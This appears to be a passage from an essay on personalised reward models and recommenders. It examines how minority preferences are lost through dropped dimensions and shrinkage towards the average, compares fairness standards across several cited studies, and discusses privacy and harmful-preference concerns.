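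### A dropped dimension

A user with an uncommon preference may get poor predictions because the model has no dimension for what they care about. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time for 95 users but only 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between two options, for the other five. Its average accuracy is 88 per cent. Adding the missing dimension and bringing the five up to 90 per cent would raise their accuracy by 40 points but the average by only two.

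A reward model may reach a respectable average accuracy without personalisation. Ma and colleagues found that the best reward models chose the right answer 70 to 75 per cent of the time with no information about the user, because many individual preferences overlap with general qualities of a good answer, such as clear structure. When they gave a model each user's actual criteria, accuracy was 98 to 99 per cent.

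In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) prove that a recommender system can lose a minority's taste completely. Their system breaks a table of users' ratings down into patterns, each with a singular value that measures how much of the table it accounts for. It discards patterns whose singular values fall below a threshold, then recommends the item with the highest predicted rating.

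For example, suppose 90 users rate film A at 1 and film B at 0, and ten users do the opposite. The two patterns have singular values of √90 (about 9.5) and √10 (about 3.2), so a system with a threshold of 5 keeps the first and discards the second. It then predicts that the ten users will rate both films at zero. It breaks the tie in favour of the more popular film, so it offers all ten film A, which they don't like.

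The theorem applies whenever the two groups like entirely different items and the threshold lies between the minority's strongest pattern and the majority's weakest. Every majority user then gets a favourite, and every minority user gets a popular item they rate at zero. The users in the example satisfy Kang's diversity condition because their tastes together cover both dimensions, but that doesn't help if the system then discards one of those dimensions.

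The theorem makes the demanding assumption that every taste within the majority is stronger than any in the minority. If the 90 majority users had 30 separate tastes, each shared by three people, each taste's singular value would be only √3, about 1.7. A threshold that removed the minority's pattern would then remove all 30 of those tastes too. Small groups are therefore at risk when everyone else is relatively alike, but the theorem doesn't mean that they always lose out.

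Fedorova and colleagues also used data from 85,238 users of the website Goodreads to train a language model to recommend books. The model chose two of four books for each test user, and at least one was correct 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for random choices. The researchers then looked at 149 cases in which a reader had wanted a book by one of ten little-known authors and the alternatives included popular authors. The model recommended the little-known book in only 47 of these cases, or 32 per cent, whereas a random choice would have done so in half. The researchers had picked authors whom the model rarely recommended correctly, so the figure doesn't represent all niche readers, but it does show that the model served some of them poorly despite its high overall score.

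They also simulated a campaign in which 80 per cent of the readers of popular books added a book by one of the ten authors to their shelves. With the new data, the model recommended the ten authors' books in about 97 per cent of the same cases, and its overall accuracy barely changed. The minority's recommendations improved in this simulation because the majority pretended to share its taste. A developer could presumably get a similar result by giving the minority's own choices more weight.

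### Shrinkage

Even if the model has the right dimension, it may place an unusual user too close to the average. Suppose users' positions follow a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1, and each answer gives a reading of the user's position with noise variance 4. After n answers, the best estimate of the user's position is the average reading multiplied by n/(n + 4).

If a user's true position is 3 and the readings average exactly 3, the estimate is 1.5 after four answers and 2.7 after 36. More answers therefore reduce shrinkage, but they can't restore a dropped dimension. A developer could tell the two problems apart by checking whether accuracy for badly served users keeps rising as they answer more questions.

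Shrinkage is still a sensible policy for most people. After four answers, it halves the average squared error, from 1 to 0.5. But for the user at 3, it raises the expected squared error from 1 to 2.5. It raises the expected squared error for anyone more than about 1.7 units from the centre, 8 per cent of the population in this example.

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) uses real ratings to argue for shrinkage. Some people give high scores to everything, and others use only a narrow range of the scale. For each of 1,394 PRISM participants, Raj fitted a line that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating from 0 to 100. The method then shrinks each line's slope and height towards the population average.

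| Conversion from score to rating | Typical error on new ratings |
|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.5 points |
| A separate line for each person, without shrinkage | 23.7 points |
| A separate line for each person, with shrinkage | 23.3 points |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6 per cent compared with one common line for everybody. With shrinkage, personal lines were worse than the common line at about three ratings but better from five ratings onwards. Without it, a personal line needed 20 ratings to match the common one.

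Shrunken personal lines improved predictions for 71.9 per cent of participants and worsened them for 28.1 per cent, compared with one line for everybody. Raj describes this as the standard trade-off of shrinkage. But one line for everybody is the most extreme form of shrinkage, so the 28.1 per cent lost out by getting a personal line at all. We need to compare personal lines with and without shrinkage to find who was harmed by the pull towards the average. In that comparison, shrinkage gave better predictions for 77.3 per cent of participants, so up to 22.7 per cent may have been better off without it. The paper doesn't report whether they were the unusual participants, though it recommends an audit of minority raters wherever extreme cases matter.

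PEBS adjusts for how people use the rating scale, not for what they like. Most of the gain came from learning who gives high ratings in general. PEBS converts scores using a separate line for each person, and as long as that line slopes upwards, the conversion can't change which of two answers scores higher. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3 per cent with or without these personal lines. The study supports shrinkage as a statistical method but can't show whether shrinkage misplaces people with uncommon preferences.

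### Equal accuracy, the worst-off, or no one worse

How a developer should respond to such gaps depends on what counts as fair. One standard is equal accuracy for every group, but a model can come closer to meeting it while being less accurate for everyone. In the DSP results, weighting the minority more heavily left a gap of 3.7 points between the groups, compared with 4.3 points for PAFO. The heavier weighting is therefore fairer by this standard, although PAFO was more accurate for both groups.

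Another standard is to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. This avoids the previous mistake but ignores everybody else. On Personal-LLM, PAFO's accuracy for its worst-served group was 75.0 per cent. For the model trained further on the minority alone, the worst-served group was the majority, at 74.5 per cent. By this standard the two models are almost equal, but PAFO's average accuracy was 88.7 per cent and the other model's was 76.3 per cent.

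It is also hard to apply to individuals. *One Adapts to Any* gives more weight in training to the half of users whom the model predicts worst. Among new users, this raised accuracy from 37.2 to 37.9 per cent for the worst-served tenth, and from 64.5 to 64.9 per cent on average. Concentrating on the tenth who were hardest to predict instead lowered average accuracy and did not help the worst-served users. Some of the hardest users may answer inconsistently, and giving their answers extra weight mostly teaches the model noise.

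Zhao and colleagues prefer a third standard, the Pareto improvement, in which at least one group gains and no group loses. This protects the majority from losses, but it also protects any advantage the majority already has. If the only way to raise the minority from 50 to 80 per cent were to lower the majority from 90 to 89, the change would fail this standard.

Whether PAFO passes also depends on which model it is compared with. It passes on both datasets against P-RLHF, but narrowly fails on DSP against the non-personalised model because the majority lost 0.04 points, which is far too small a loss to matter. Because the standard applies to group averages, individual users may still be worse off.

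Personalisation can serve some groups worse even when it helps overall. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) tested ways of adapting language models to each user's sensitivity to toxic language. Every method improved the overall match between model and user, but one matched mixed-race users less well than the unmodified model did.

I would first check any new model against the third standard, since harm to an existing group calls for an explanation. Failing it shouldn't automatically rule a model out, because a small loss for many people can be worth a large gain for a few. Applying any of the standards requires accuracy figures for separate groups, and most of the studies of personalised reward models covered so far report only averages.

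### Preferences that a system shouldn't serve

A model that learns uncommon preferences better will also learn the harmful ones better. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that personalised reward models may preserve biased or harmful preferences more effectively. A developer might conclude that leaving uncommon preferences out is safer.

Dropping a dimension is a poor way to filter out harmful preferences, because it removes preferences that few people hold. It would discard a taste for literary answers and keep a common prejudice. A developer can instead learn what users want and set separate limits on what the system will do for anybody. Deciding who sets those limits is still difficult, but the limits are at least explicit.

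Privacy is a harder objection, because the information that helps a system serve users with uncommon preferences also makes them easier to identify. If three unrelated preferences are each held by 5 per cent of people, one person in 8,000 holds all three. That is about 12 people in a system with 100,000 users, and a few more details could single one of them out. An unusual preference about how medical or religious questions are answered may also reveal something the user never meant to disclose.

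PAFO still needs group labels during training, though not afterward, and it keeps a vector and a history for each user. A developer could reduce the risk by letting users state a preference for a single conversation without storing it, or by keeping user vectors on users' own devices. Users who decline any profile will get answers suited to the average, so those with unusual tastes will give up more than those with common ones.

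### Less accurate, or pulled to the middle?

Researchers could check the Squad's scores against the members' public positions. None of these studies of AI systems makes an equivalent comparison for users. They measure whether a model predicts people's choices, and a model can predict badly without moving anyone toward the middle.

The below-chance results for VPL and GPO come closest to showing a pull in a particular direction. A model that was only uncertain about the DSP minority would be right about half the time. Accuracy near 30 per cent means the models were predicting the majority's preferences for them. But these simulated users belonged to separate types and had no positions on a common scale, so none was extreme in the way the Squad was.

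Eldagla and colleagues examined the user vectors. Their model represents each user as a direction shared by the whole population plus a personal deviation. On PRISM and Community Alignment, users' directions were close to the shared one, as we would expect if the model had pulled unusual people towards the average. On Community Alignment, removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Fitting a deviation for a new user from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points less accurate.

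Shrinkage doesn't seem to explain this, because the deviations still didn't help when the researchers removed the penalty that kept them small. They also didn't help for users with at least 200 comparisons. The method can find personal differences when they are large. When the researchers altered PRISM's data so that two groups had opposite preferences, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The real users may have been more alike than those two groups, or they may have differed in ways the model couldn't represent. We can't tell which from this study, because nobody knows the users' true directions.

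Eldagla and colleagues also found that the code released with LoRe formatted chosen and rejected answers differently, so a model could tell them apart without learning anything about preferences. After they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98 to 59 per cent, no better than the reward model it started from. Eldagla and colleagues report that the LoRe team privately confirmed that the fault had affected its published results. The 71 per cent that LoRe reported on PRISM is therefore not reliable evidence that a few answers are enough to serve a new user well.

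A direct test for misplacement would need evidence of people's positions besides their choices between answers. Researchers could ask participants to edit an answer until it suited them exactly, then locate the edited answer in the learned value space. If the system consistently placed participants closer to the centre than their edited answers, with the largest gaps for people far from the centre, that would be the first direct evidence that AI systems misplace extreme users as NOMINATE misplaced the Squad.
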